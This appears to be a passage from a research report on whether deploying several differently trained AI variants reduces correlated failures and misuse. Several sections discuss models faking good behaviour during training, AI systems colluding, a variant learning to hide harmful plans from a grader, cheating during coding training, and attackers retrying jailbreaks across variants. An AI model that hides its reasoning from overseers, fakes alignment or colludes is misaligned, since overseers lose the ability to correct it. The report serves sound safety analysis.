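Counting joint failures directly takes many tests when failures are rare. It would help to know in advance which models are likely to differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from ordinary answers. They collected about 190,000 replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shorten the replies of two models together. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined, the distance between them is:

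[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

If two replies each compress to 100 bytes and the joined text compresses to 150, the distance is 0.5. Shared patterns make the joined text compress to fewer bytes, which reduces the distance. Two texts can also seem close just because they use the same characters at similar rates, so Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement with the bytes in random order and removed the part of the distance explained by character frequency. They interpret the remaining distance as a sign of how different the processes that produced the texts are.

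They then gave the models questions from ten benchmarks and counted how often each of the 703 pairs of models chose the same wrong answer, correcting for chance. More distant pairs shared fewer failures. The correlation between the pairs' rank by distance and their rank by shared failures was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), holding constant the models' accuracy and how similar their replies were in meaning. The corrected rate of shared failure fell by about half from the closest group of pairs to the most distant, from 0.167 to 0.086. Similarity in meaning did not predict shared failures by itself, as the rates at its two extremes were 0.141 and 0.139.

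The relationship is weak, with a rank correlation of −0.216 that accounts for less than 5% of the variation remaining after the controls. The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing distant models makes a system more reliable. Their measure might help a developer decide which pairs of variants to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

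### Questions that defeat every model

Most of the studies so far compare two models at a time, but with three or more variants, the pairs don't determine how often all of them fail. Suppose three variants each fail on 10% of requests, and any two fail together on 2%. These figures fit both of the following cases:

| | All three fail | Exactly two fail | A majority vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever two fail, the third does too | 2% | 0% | 2% |
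| All three never fail together | 0% | 6% | 6% |

Voting works better in the first case, while having one sound variant to fall back on is more valuable in the second. A developer has to consider all its variants together and how it intends to use them.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied *β*, the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. A system that always returns the answer of one of its models can't have an accuracy above 1 − *β*, however it chooses. Chen put the same questions to 67 models from 21 providers. In the paper's June 2026 version, every model was wrong on 17 of 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, so *β* was 5.2%. That was about 2.5 times what a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, and Chen took the difference as evidence of blind spots that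 all the models share.

An audit overturned the finding. In September 2026, Chen published a correction on the project's page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). All 17 cases were errors in the evaluation. Sixteen were grading errors. For example, one official answer was written as "x=5", which no response could match. In the remaining case, an answer had been cut short. After the correction, there was no MATH-500 question that every model got wrong.

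The other results changed in the same direction. In June, all the models had seemed to fail on 10 of 79 graduate-level science questions when they had to answer without multiple-choice options. Most of those ten couldn't be answered without the options. Chen then screened the exam for questions that could be answered without them, and at least one model was right on each of the 54 that passed. Under a stricter rule that required all five judges to accept an answer, all the models failed on the same four questions. Under the standard grading, the only shared failure that remained across the benchmarks was on 1 of 124 questions from the exam set MMLU-Pro, and reviewers considered it ambiguous.

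By the rule of three, finding no shared failures in 330 questions is still consistent with a shared-failure rate of up to about 1 in 110. The test is also easy to pass, because only one of the 67 models has to get each question right. A developer with three variants of one base model has far fewer chances of getting a correct answer. The best model in Chen's study got about 99% of the MATH-500 questions right, which left only about four that other models could have answered where it failed.

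Bad grading can also hide shared failures. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that a grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a 2026 comparison of two kinds of automatic grader, found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a grader built for making decisions. If a developer has a related model grade both variants, the results may never show the failures that all three share. Someone has to read a sample of the cases that both variants seem to fail, and of those that both seem to pass.

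### Errors that change from run to run

A language model can fail on a request once and succeed the next time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into a systematic part, which is the same in every run, and a part that varies between runs:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models were tested on exam questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations. In all of these, the longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that varied from run to run. More capable models didn't consistently have a smaller share of this kind of error.

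Adding a second variant does not diversify this random part of the error. Suppose A fails on a particular request in 10% of runs, purely by chance. If 1,000 users send the request, about 100 get a failure. If half of them get B instead, and B also fails in 10% of runs, about 100 users still get a failure. If the request is run twice, both runs fail 1% of the time, whether both use A or one uses A and the other uses B.

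A systematic error makes A fail for all 1,000 users or for none, so it matters a lot whether B has the same error. The earlier examples describe this kind of error, since a single deployment in them is either entirely faulty or entirely sound. If errors on long tasks mostly vary by chance, a second variant helps a developer less on those tasks than the examples suggest.

Hägele and colleagues did this research in the summer of 2025. Their method measures errors against a known right answer, which they note limits what they can conclude about open-ended goals and hidden objectives. Systematic errors can still do harm even when other errors vary randomly between runs. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, groups of programs from one model got only about a quarter of the gain that independent failures would have given, so the programs shared many of their failures.

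### Safeguards and hidden aims

Most of these measurements come from exams and programming problems, where a model fails because it lacks the knowledge or skill to answer correctly. But a model can help someone grow a pathogen only if it can give correct instructions and its safeguards don't block them. Knowing that two variants miss the same chemistry questions therefore helps very little in predicting whether the same prompt would get past the safeguards of both.

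Some of the measures don't carry over either. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. A model that should refuse a request fails mainly by complying, so the developer needs to know how often both variants comply with the same request. In the jailbreak study by Chang, Kuo and colleagues, which comes closer to measuring this, variants of one small base model shared nearly all their weak points. Variants of a single base model are also the cheapest for a developer to make. For misuse, it would be safer to assume that their failures are highly correlated than to use a lower correlation from a benchmark, though larger models may behave differently.

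The harmfulness scores in the fine-tuning study can't show whether a different random seed is enough to make variants fail on different requests. Whether or not two copies have the same score, they could fail on mostly the same requests or mostly different ones. Finding out would require comparing the copies request by request.

The developer needs to know how likely both variants are to have the same hidden aim. A benchmark with thousands of questions provides thousands of observations of two variants' errors, but the pair provides only one observation of whether the training process produces the same aim twice. Suppose a developer trained five pairs of variants, each variant had a 10% chance of having a hidden aim, and the developer could detect the aim perfectly. Even if the variants acquired the aim independently, there would be a 37% chance (0.82⁵) that no pair contained exactly one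 variant with it. The developer would then have little evidence about whether the variants in a pair acquire the aim independently or always together.

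## How could a developer make variants that fail differently?

Developers have little evidence about shared hidden aims, so they have to judge in advance which differences in training are likely to cause different faults. The first difference to consider is when the variants' training diverges.

### Late forks and early forks

Suppose pretraining a model costs $100 million and post-training each variant costs $5 million. Four variants built from the same pretrained model would cost $120 million in total, while four with separate pretraining runs would cost $420 million. But the variants built from the same pretrained model would share any flaws it has.

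Let *s* be the chance that the shared part of training leaves a serious fault in two variants, and *u* the chance that each variant's own later training adds one, independently of the other's:

P(a given variant is faulty) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*u*

P(both are faulty) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*u*²

Each variant in the table has a 10% chance of being faulty, and the rows differ only in how much of that chance comes from shared training. The last column gives the expected harm of an even split under the cubic danger function, as a share of the full harm.

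| Shared fault (*s*) | Fault from own training (*u*) | Both faulty | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 6.4% |
| 2% | 8.2% | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| 0% | 10% | 1% | 3.25% |

An earlier fork helps by reducing the training that the two variants share. It doesn't make either variant safer by itself. The formula also assumes that training after the fork adds faults independently. That is doubtful if two variants with separate base models get the same post-training data, rewards and automatic graders, because a flaw in any of those can reach both variants.

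The jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues suggests that the base model affects even faults that arise in post-training, such as a weak tendency to refuse. A late fork may therefore not be enough to make variants differ in these faults.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Research on subliminal learning gives more direct evidence that variants of one base model are closely linked. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. In one example, they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. Although the numbers contained no reference to cats, the student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal.

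Cloud and colleagues found this only when teacher and student had the same base model. To find out which part of the "same model" matters, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models whose pretraining runs differ in known ways. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. For the Pythia family, the results were:

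| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The rise is the percentage-point increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. Late-forked variants belong in the top row, and each of the other rows requires a second pretraining run. Changing only the order of the training data reduced the median rise to about a sixth. The pattern was weaker in the OLMo family, where the median was 9.6 points for the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 for different ones. Separate pretraining doesn't rule out strong transfer. In one Pythia run where teacher and student shared neither starting weights nor data order,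 the rise was 61 points.

Skills can pass between models in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model learned to count letters better from a more skilled teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. In the best setup, its accuracy rose from about 27% to 60%. A student with a different base model from the teacher's scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control's 9.3%.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that training on the teacher's output pushes the student's internal activity in a direction that also produces the trait. That direction makes the teacher's text easier to predict, most reliably when the text comes from the same model, because part of the direction is specific to that model.

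The strength of the effect depends a lot on how the developer trains the student. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named cats 3% of the time when they updated all the weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only a very small add-on to the weights, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They also found that other ways of limiting how far the weights move strengthen transfer, and Tang and colleagues saw transfer without LoRA. These findings conflict with *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, which attributes the whole effect to LoRA. Developers often make late forks with light training of the kind LoRA provides.

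If a developer uses one variant to write another's training data, the second may pick up traits that no filter can find in the text. Data from a model with a different pretraining run would be safer. Two variants of one base model may also develop the same fault without exchanging data, but this is less certain. The experiments make it more plausible, since the same training text moves both models in similar directions, but they measured only copying between models, and mostly involved small models and harmless preferences.

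### Techniques that share weaknesses

The developer can also vary the technique it uses to make each variant behave well. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai compared seven techniques:

- Human feedback trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly.
- AI feedback has another model do the rating, guided by a written set of principles.
- Weak-to-strong training teaches a capable model from the imperfect labels of a weaker supervisor.
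- Debate has two models argue opposite sides before a human judge and rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering finds patterns in a network's activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification has a person break a hard task into parts that weaker models can do, then trains those models on the combined result.

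They asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions. The technique may be so expensive, or reduce performance so much, that developers won't use it. Models may become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps. Models may learn early in training to fake good behaviour. The AI systems involved may collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may cause bad behaviour in general. Judging work may be not much easier than doing it. Good behaviour learned in training may carry over to new situations in dangerous ways.

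| Technique | Cost | Ability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Narrow training | Hard judging | Bad carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
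| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

"Yes" means that the technique may fail under that condition. The three techniques that are easiest to add to an existing model share five of the seven failure conditions, so a developer that trains one variant with human feedback and another with AI feedback gets little protection. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because bad carry-over is the only condition that could make both fail.

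Their analysis is exploratory, and the table doesn't always match their discussion. For example, the table doesn't count deception or collusion as conditions under which iterated amplification fails, but according to the discussion, models trained this way may be prone to both. Counting shared conditions also doesn't measure how correlated failures are, because two techniques that share one very likely condition may fail together more often than two that share five unlikely ones. Cost differs from the other conditions because it stops developers from using a technique but doesn't make the technique fail in a model that has it.

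Dung and Mai were considering layers of protection on the same system, which suggests combining techniques in one variant instead of splitting users between variants. Suppose each condition has an independent 5% chance of arising and always defeats the techniques marked "yes". Debate then fails 22.6% of the time, representation engineering fails 9.8% of the time, and both fail at once 5.9% of the time. If one variant uses debate and the other uses representation engineering, an even split of users has an expected harm of 8.5% under the cubic danger function. If every user gets a single variant with both techniques, and either technique is enough to keep it safe, the expected harm is 5.9%. Combining the techniques gives a lower expected harm under any danger function, because the combined variant is faulty only when both separate variants would be.

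Splitting users between variants is therefore more useful for techniques that one model can't combine. Dung and Mai consider the feedback methods, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering largely compatible with each other and with today's training. Debate and iterated amplification rely on a model learning its abilities and its good behaviour in one process, and Scientist AI requires a new design. To make variants with these techniques, a developer may have to fork development early, so the techniques whose weaknesses differ most may also be the most expensive to use side by side.

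### Changing the objective or the data

A developer can also keep the technique and change what it rewards, for example by rewarding one variant only for its final answers and another for its written reasoning as well. Rewarding the second variant's reasoning discourages it from openly planning something harmful, but also encourages it to hide such a plan. The first variant is under less pressure to hide its reasoning, but it may learn to reach good-looking answers by bad methods. These faults differ, but both variants could still become sycophantic if a grader scores flattery highly.

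Training on different data prevents an error in one dataset from reaching every variant. But if the developer divides a fixed amount of data, each variant learns from less. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) measured this drawback with small language models. They divided Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a pretrained model and trained each copy on its part. The copies then wrote new text, which Hodel and West pooled, shuffled and divided among the copies for the next round of training.

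In Hodel and West's experiment, a single model trained on all the data was best at predicting real Wikipedia text in the first round. Over ten rounds, a group of four models had the best average score, because the single model deteriorated quickly when it learned from its own output. The group of 16 started out poorly but improved. So a set of variants that looks worse at first can do better later, at least when models keep learning from model-written text. The experiment measured prediction, and its results don't show that the models would have had different safety faults.

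### Removing or isolating an ability

To make a variant that can't explain how to grow a pathogen, a developer can filter the relevant texts out of the pretraining data. The variant then never learns their contents, but it needs its own pretraining run. Unlearning instead trains a finished model to do badly on hazardous material while keeping its other abilities. This takes less compute and lets variants share a pretraining run, but it may only suppress the knowledge. To test for this, the developer can retrain the model on a little hazardous material. If the ability returns much faster than a model without the knowledge could learn it, some of the knowledge was still there.

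Gradient routing separates the knowledge during training. A gradient tells the training program how to change each weight to reduce the model's error on an example. Normally every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient *g* by a mask *m* that depends on the example:

new weight = old weight − *α* × *m* × *g*

Here *α* is the size of the training step. When a training example is about pathogens, the developer sets *m* to 1 in one chosen part of the network and to 0 everywhere else, so only that part learns from the example. After training, the developer can switch that part off and check whether the model has lost the ability. Some hazardous examples will have no label and will also train the rest of the network. But if the chosen part already predicts such text well, the error is small and the rest of the network learns less from those examples.

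A developer could use gradient routing to isolate several abilities in separate parts of a network during one training run. If it can switch three parts on or off separately, it gets eight (2³) variants without eight pretraining runs. All eight share the rest of the network, though, so any unknown fault there is in every variant. Gradient routing works best for a known hazard whose examples the developer can label.

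A hidden aim is harder to isolate because nobody can label the examples that produce it. The developer could instead give each training environment, such as coding or customer service, its own part of the network. If the model learned to cheat during coding training, switching off the coding part might remove that tendency, along with some of its coding skill. However, an aim learned in one environment might not stay in that environment's part of the network.

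For a known hazard, removing the dangerous knowledge from a model may also make it unnecessary to split users between variants. If the variant without that knowledge works just as well in other respects, the developer can offer it to everyone and needs a second variant only for people with a good reason to use the knowledge, such as vaccine researchers.

### When the worse technique is the better second choice

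In the earlier examples, a second variant with twice the chance of being faulty could still reduce expected harm. A developer therefore has a reason to invest in a technique that is worse by itself than the best one but fails under different conditions. Dung and Mai similarly argue that research should often favour such techniques over more reliable ones that share weaknesses.

Suppose variant A has a 10% chance of being faulty. The developer can add A′, made with a similar technique, or B, made with a very different one. A′ also has a 10% chance, but the chance that it and A are both faulty is 8%. B has a 20% chance, independent of A's, so the chance that both are faulty is 2%. If *f* is the harm when one faulty variant serves half of the traffic, as a share of the full harm, then an even split has an expected harm of:

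*f* × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) + (1 − 2*f*) × *r*

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two variants' chances of being faulty, and *r* is the chance that both are. Under the cubic function, *f* is ⅛, and the expected harm is 8.5% with A and A′ but 5.25% with A and B. B would remain the better variant to pair with A until its chance of being faulty reached about 36%.

B's advantage depends on the danger function and on how much its faults differ from A's. If *f* is 0.4, the function is still convex, but the expected harm is 12.4% with B, compared with 9.6% with A′ and 10% if everyone gets A. If *f* stays at ⅛ but A and B are both faulty 8% of the time, the expected harm with B is 9.75%, again higher than with A′. For hidden aims, the developer has to rely on an argument about why the techniques would fail differently. A developer that overestimates that difference gives users a worse variant for little benefit.

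The developer can also benefit from B without deploying it, by keeping it in reserve. In 100 cases, A is faulty in 10, and A′ is also faulty in 8 of those 10. So if a fault appears in A, A′ has only a 20% chance of being sound, while B has an 80% chance. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change. Keeping B in reserve can help even if the danger function isn't convex, but the developer has to notice the fault before it does its damage and pay for a variant that may never be used.

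### A thousand sets of values

A developer's written statement of values, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is also called a constitution. *A Thousand AI Constitutions*, a 2026 paper, argues that each leading laboratory should write many constitutions with different sets of values and train a different kind of AI on each. It claims that this would reduce risk, increase political legitimacy, create value that a single kind of AI could not, and avoid locking in one set of values.

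Training variants on different constitutions would reduce the risk from a mistake in any one constitution. If one puts too much weight on obeying the operator, models trained on the others may not have the same flaw. But training can also fail to give a model the values in its constitution, whatever they are. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that a thousand AIs don't help if they all end up caring about slightly different strange things. AI feedback, which uses a constitution, may fail under six of Dung and Mai's seven conditions, and changing the constitution wouldn't obviously prevent any of those six.

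In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) changed only the constitution, training one model on principles drawn from public input and another on a standard constitution. According to Anthropic, the two models did equally well in language and mathematics, and users found no significant difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. Average ratings can't show whether the models failed on different requests, but the result gives no sign that a new constitution alone changes a model's failures very much.

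The case for legitimacy has better evidence, though it doesn't require a thousand documents. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, asked 1,649 people in the United States to choose between safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Each value was the priority of less than a third of them. The researchers compared these preferences with the default behaviour of 23 kinds of leading model. They calculated that offering users two models, one that put honesty first and one that put autonomy first, would leave them with 47% less regret on average than offering all 23. A few well-chosen constitutions can therefore satisfy more people than many similar ones.

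This benefit depends on users getting the model that suits them. Under a random split, someone who values honesty most could get the model that puts autonomy first. Legitimacy also depends on who writes the constitutions. If one company writes them all, it still chooses every value set on offer, however many there are. *Living constitutions* (2026) instead proposes that the public help write and revise a constitution, which could make even a single document more legitimate.

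The argument about new value is strongest for models that work together. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) draw on research on groups and on science to argue that deep breakthroughs are more likely to come from AI agents that think differently than from one superintelligent agent. But agents with different values may not think differently about a scientific problem, and a developer that only divides its users among models gets no collaboration. If the models learn from one another's output, as in Hodel and West's experiment, subliminal learning could make those with the same base model more alike, and the group would lose some of the variety that made it useful.

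Using many constitutions makes it less likely that a single set of values becomes permanent by default. But it doesn't guarantee that any of them can change, and one set of values could still dominate if most users choose the same model. A single constitution with a reliable revision process would also address lock-in.

More constitutions also mean more chances of a bad one. If each of a thousand has an independent 1% chance of producing a dangerous model, at least one dangerous model is almost certain. If the models get equal traffic and the cubic danger function holds, the expected harm is about a millionth of the full harm, because only about 1% of the traffic reaches dangerous models. If any traffic to a dangerous model is enough to cause the full harm, that harm is almost certain. The thousandth constitution is also likely to be worse than the first if the developer starts with the values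 it considers best.

The developer is responsible for all of these models, including those built on values it thinks are worse. *From Application-Layer Simulation to Native Meta-Architecture* (2026) argues that systems that develop in different ways can be as safe as uniform ones if the developer sets ethical limits that none may cross, audits every change and can reverse it, and restricts risky actions. It accepts that this takes more monitoring and does not settle whether the benefits are worth it. R Street Institute's *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* similarly favours different moral temperaments for general-purpose models, but within firm legal rules and with stricter ethics for especially consequential professions. Models built this way could differ on questions where reasonable people disagree, but they would share the rules meant to prevent the worst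 harms, so a mistake in those rules would affect every model.

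## What happens when people who intend harm look for the weakest variant?

A mistake in one constitution affects only the people who use the models trained on it. This protects most users from accidents, because they didn't choose their model for its mistake. How often accidents happen therefore depends on how much traffic the faulty variant serves. But someone who wants help with a crime might choose a model for its mistake, and if one variant refuses, they can try the next.

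### The weakest variant sets the risk

Suppose a developer offers A and B in a menu and knows how often a determined attacker gets useful help from each:

| | Fraud | Malware | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| B | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Attacker chooses A or B | 10% | 5% | 3% |

The attacker picks A for malware and B for pathogens, so offering both is riskier than offering either one alone. If *m*ᵢ is the misuse rate of variant *i* for some kind of harm, the rate for the whole set is:

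*M* = max(*m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*_N)

For each kind of misuse, attackers will look for the variant that is weakest against it, so adding a variant either leaves the risk unchanged or raises it. Moving 99% of ordinary users to a safer variant doesn't help, because attackers will be among the 1% still using the weak one. To reduce the risk, the developer has to withdraw the weak variant, strengthen it or restrict who can use it.

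Companies' own reports show that attackers use more than one model. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was increasingly disrupting people who seemed to use several AI models, and added in its 2026 report of the same name that they may use different models at different points in an operation. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but, with one exception, not its Fable or Mythos-class models. Attackers may have found the first three easier to misuse, but price, access and release dates could also explain the pattern, and the report covers only the misuse that Anthropic caught.

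### Random assignment and repeated accounts

If the developer assigns variants at random and doesn't offer a menu, an attacker can't choose the weak variant but can keep drawing until it comes up. Suppose the weak variant serves 10% of accounts and the system assigns each account independently. Someone with *k* accounts meets the weak variant with probability:

1 − 0.9^*k*

If a developer randomly assigns a weak variant to 10% of accounts, an attacker has a 10% chance of getting it with one account, 52% with seven and 88% with 20. To keep the chance below 5% for an attacker with 20 accounts, the developer would have to limit the weak variant to about 1 account in 400. If the system instead draws a variant for each request, an attacker with only one account has an 88% chance of reaching the weak variant within 20 requests.

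With a share *x* in place of 10%, the formula is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*k*, which is concave in *x* whenever *k* is more than one. Repeated accounts can therefore make a split harmful even if the danger function would be linear for people with one account each. They are a real problem. In *Russian-speaking malware tooling* (2025), OpenAI linked accounts it had banned to a single operator who managed several of them.

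Limiting everyone to one account would stop this kind of search, but with enough attackers, some would still get the weak variant. Among 100 attackers, about ten would get it, and the chance that none would is about 0.003%. If one success is enough to cause a catastrophe, random assignment gives almost no protection.

### When a hidden split stops more attacks

Research on security games supports the opposite conclusion. In these games, a defender with limited resources has to protect several targets, as Conitzer (2016) explains in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*. The defender commits to a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities for the possible arrangements of guards. The attacker observes the probabilities and picks the best target without knowing which arrangement is in use that day. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) lists uses of this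 approach in dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, fare inspections on the Los Angeles Metro and Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour.

Suppose variant A stops one kind of attack 95% of the time and another kind 50% of the time, while B does the reverse. The table gives the attacker's chance of success with one attempt:

| | First kind | Second kind | Attacker's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
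| Everyone gets A | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone gets B | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Hidden even split | 27.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

Under the hidden split, half of the attacks of each kind reach the variant that is good at stopping them, so the attacker succeeds with probability ½ × 5% + ½ × 50%, or 27.5%. The weakest-variant rule would give 50%, because it assumes that the attacker can match the attack to the variant. The developer could even announce the 50:50 split. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) points out that, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, committing to the best mixed strategy in advance does not leave the defender worse off.

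The benefit depends on three conditions:

- The assignment stays hidden.
- The attacker gets few retries.
- The developer notices failed attempts.

If the attacker learns which variant is answering before choosing an attack, the success rate returns to 50%. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the general point that a mixed strategy can't do better than the best fixed choice if its draw is revealed. Unlike an airport, which can keep tomorrow's patrol route secret, a chatbot may reveal its variant to users through the model's name on the screen or the way it writes.

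The effect of retries depends on how the attacker uses them. Suppose the system draws a new variant for each attempt, and each attack either always works on a given variant or never does. Suppose also that whether an attack works on variant A is independent of whether it works on variant B.

| Attempts | A alone, same attack repeated | Split, same attack repeated | A alone, new attack each time | Split, new attack each time |
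|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 27.5% | 50% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 75% | 47% |
| 5 | 50% | 51% | 97% | 80% |
| 20 | 50% | 52.5% | nearly 100% | 99.8% |

Repeating a failed attack against A alone achieves nothing, but against the split it eventually reaches both variants and has a 52.5% chance of working on at least one. By the fifth attempt, the split is a worse defence than A alone. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this weakness of random defences the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. An attacker with a new attack for each attempt does better against A alone than against the split, but after 20 attempts both defences have almost certainly failed.

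Noticing failures limits the number of retries. If an attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and the developer notices a failed one and excludes the attacker for good with probability *d*, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being excluded is:

*s* / [*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)]

If the developer notices a tenth of failed attacks, an attacker who uses a new attack each time has a 91% chance of succeeding before being excluded against A alone, and a 79% chance against the split. If the developer notices half of them, the chances are 67% and 43%. The exclusion has to apply to the person, because otherwise the attacker can start again with a new account.

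### How randomised defences have failed

Most experiments with randomly chosen models have used image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. An attacker changes a picture slightly so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that for any fixed classifier there is a mixture of classifiers with a better worst-case guarantee. The proof doesn't guarantee that a particular mixture will be better.

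*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) had earlier tested random selection among three differently designed networks that read handwritten digits. Under attack, each network on its own mislabelled between 88% and 98% of the images. Random selection reduced this to 76% when each network was equally likely to be chosen, and to 70% with the best mix of probabilities. The gain was small because the networks shared many weaknesses. The attack designed for one network fooled it 88% of the time and fooled each of the others about 64% of the time.

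They then trained the networks to resist such attacks. Based on the networks' error rates, an even split would have mislabelled about 23% of the images under the most effective attack, compared with 20% for the best single network. Giving that network 60% of the images and the second-best 40% would have reduced this to about 16%. However, they tried the most effective attack on only 20 images, so these differences could be due to chance. The example still shows why a developer can't assume that an even split is best.

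Later researchers found that some of the reported gains were not real. The 2020 study had reported an improvement of about 15 percentage points, but *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) showed that the standard attacks can miss weaknesses in a random mixture. Two groups broke the 2020 defence with better attacks.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice between two models helps. Let *m*_A and *m*_B be the shares of cases in which an attacker can defeat each model, and *q* the share in which each can be defeated but no single attack defeats both. An even split then has a misuse rate of:

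½ × (*m*_A + *m*_B − *q*)

This is lower than the rate for the better model only if *q* is larger than the difference between *m*_A and *m*_B. For example, if the rates are 40% and 50% and *q* is 20%, the split lowers the rate from 40% to 35%. If *q* is 5%, the split raises it to 42.5%. A random choice between two models can at best halve the worse one's rate. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that *q* is hard to make large in practice, because an attack that works on one model often works on another.

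The formula applies to any pair of classifiers, but it assumes the attacker gets one attempt per case. For variants of one base language model, *q* is likely to be small, since Chang and colleagues found that small variants of this kind share nearly all their weak points. If *q* is zero, the split's rate is the average of the two variants' rates, which is never lower than the better variant's.

Other defences use randomness within one model, for example by adding random noise to a picture. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that even an enormous number of random choices may not make a system much harder to attack, because an attack that works against a moderate number of them often works against the rest. Lucas and colleagues replaced the random noise in three such defences with fixed noise and found that most of the protection remained. One defence labelled 88% of attacked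 images correctly with random noise, 67% with one fixed pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. Lucas and colleagues advise developers to avoid randomness where possible, partly because fixed defences are easier to test.

### Misuse that involves several models

The attacks described so far need only one variant to fail. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found that people can misuse models in combination even when tests of each model alone suggest it is safe. The misuse rate for the whole set is therefore at least as high as the weakest variant's, and may be higher.

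Companies' safety frameworks have been slow to cover this risk. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) notes that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind focus on attacks against a company's own models and don't mention protection against harmful combinations.

Researchers have made more progress on detection. A monitor that judges one conversation at a time can miss misuse spread across several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups related conversations from different accounts and looks for signs of a shared purpose. In simulated traffic, it caught such misuse about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, while adding almost no delay to about 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as ordinary traffic grew, and a large service has far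 more traffic than the simulation did.

In a mixed deployment, this kind of monitoring has to cover every variant. If the developer keeps separate records for A and B, the evidence from one is missing when someone switches to the other. A shared record also lets the developer notice a person who makes the same request to each variant in turn, which few ordinary users have reason to do.

### Setting safeguards for the whole set

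Before adding a variant, a developer should record the highest misuse rate in the set for each kind of harm, and test combinations as well as single variants. Two variants form only one combination, but five form 26 combinations of two or more. No developer could test all of them thoroughly, and that count excludes combinations with other companies' models.

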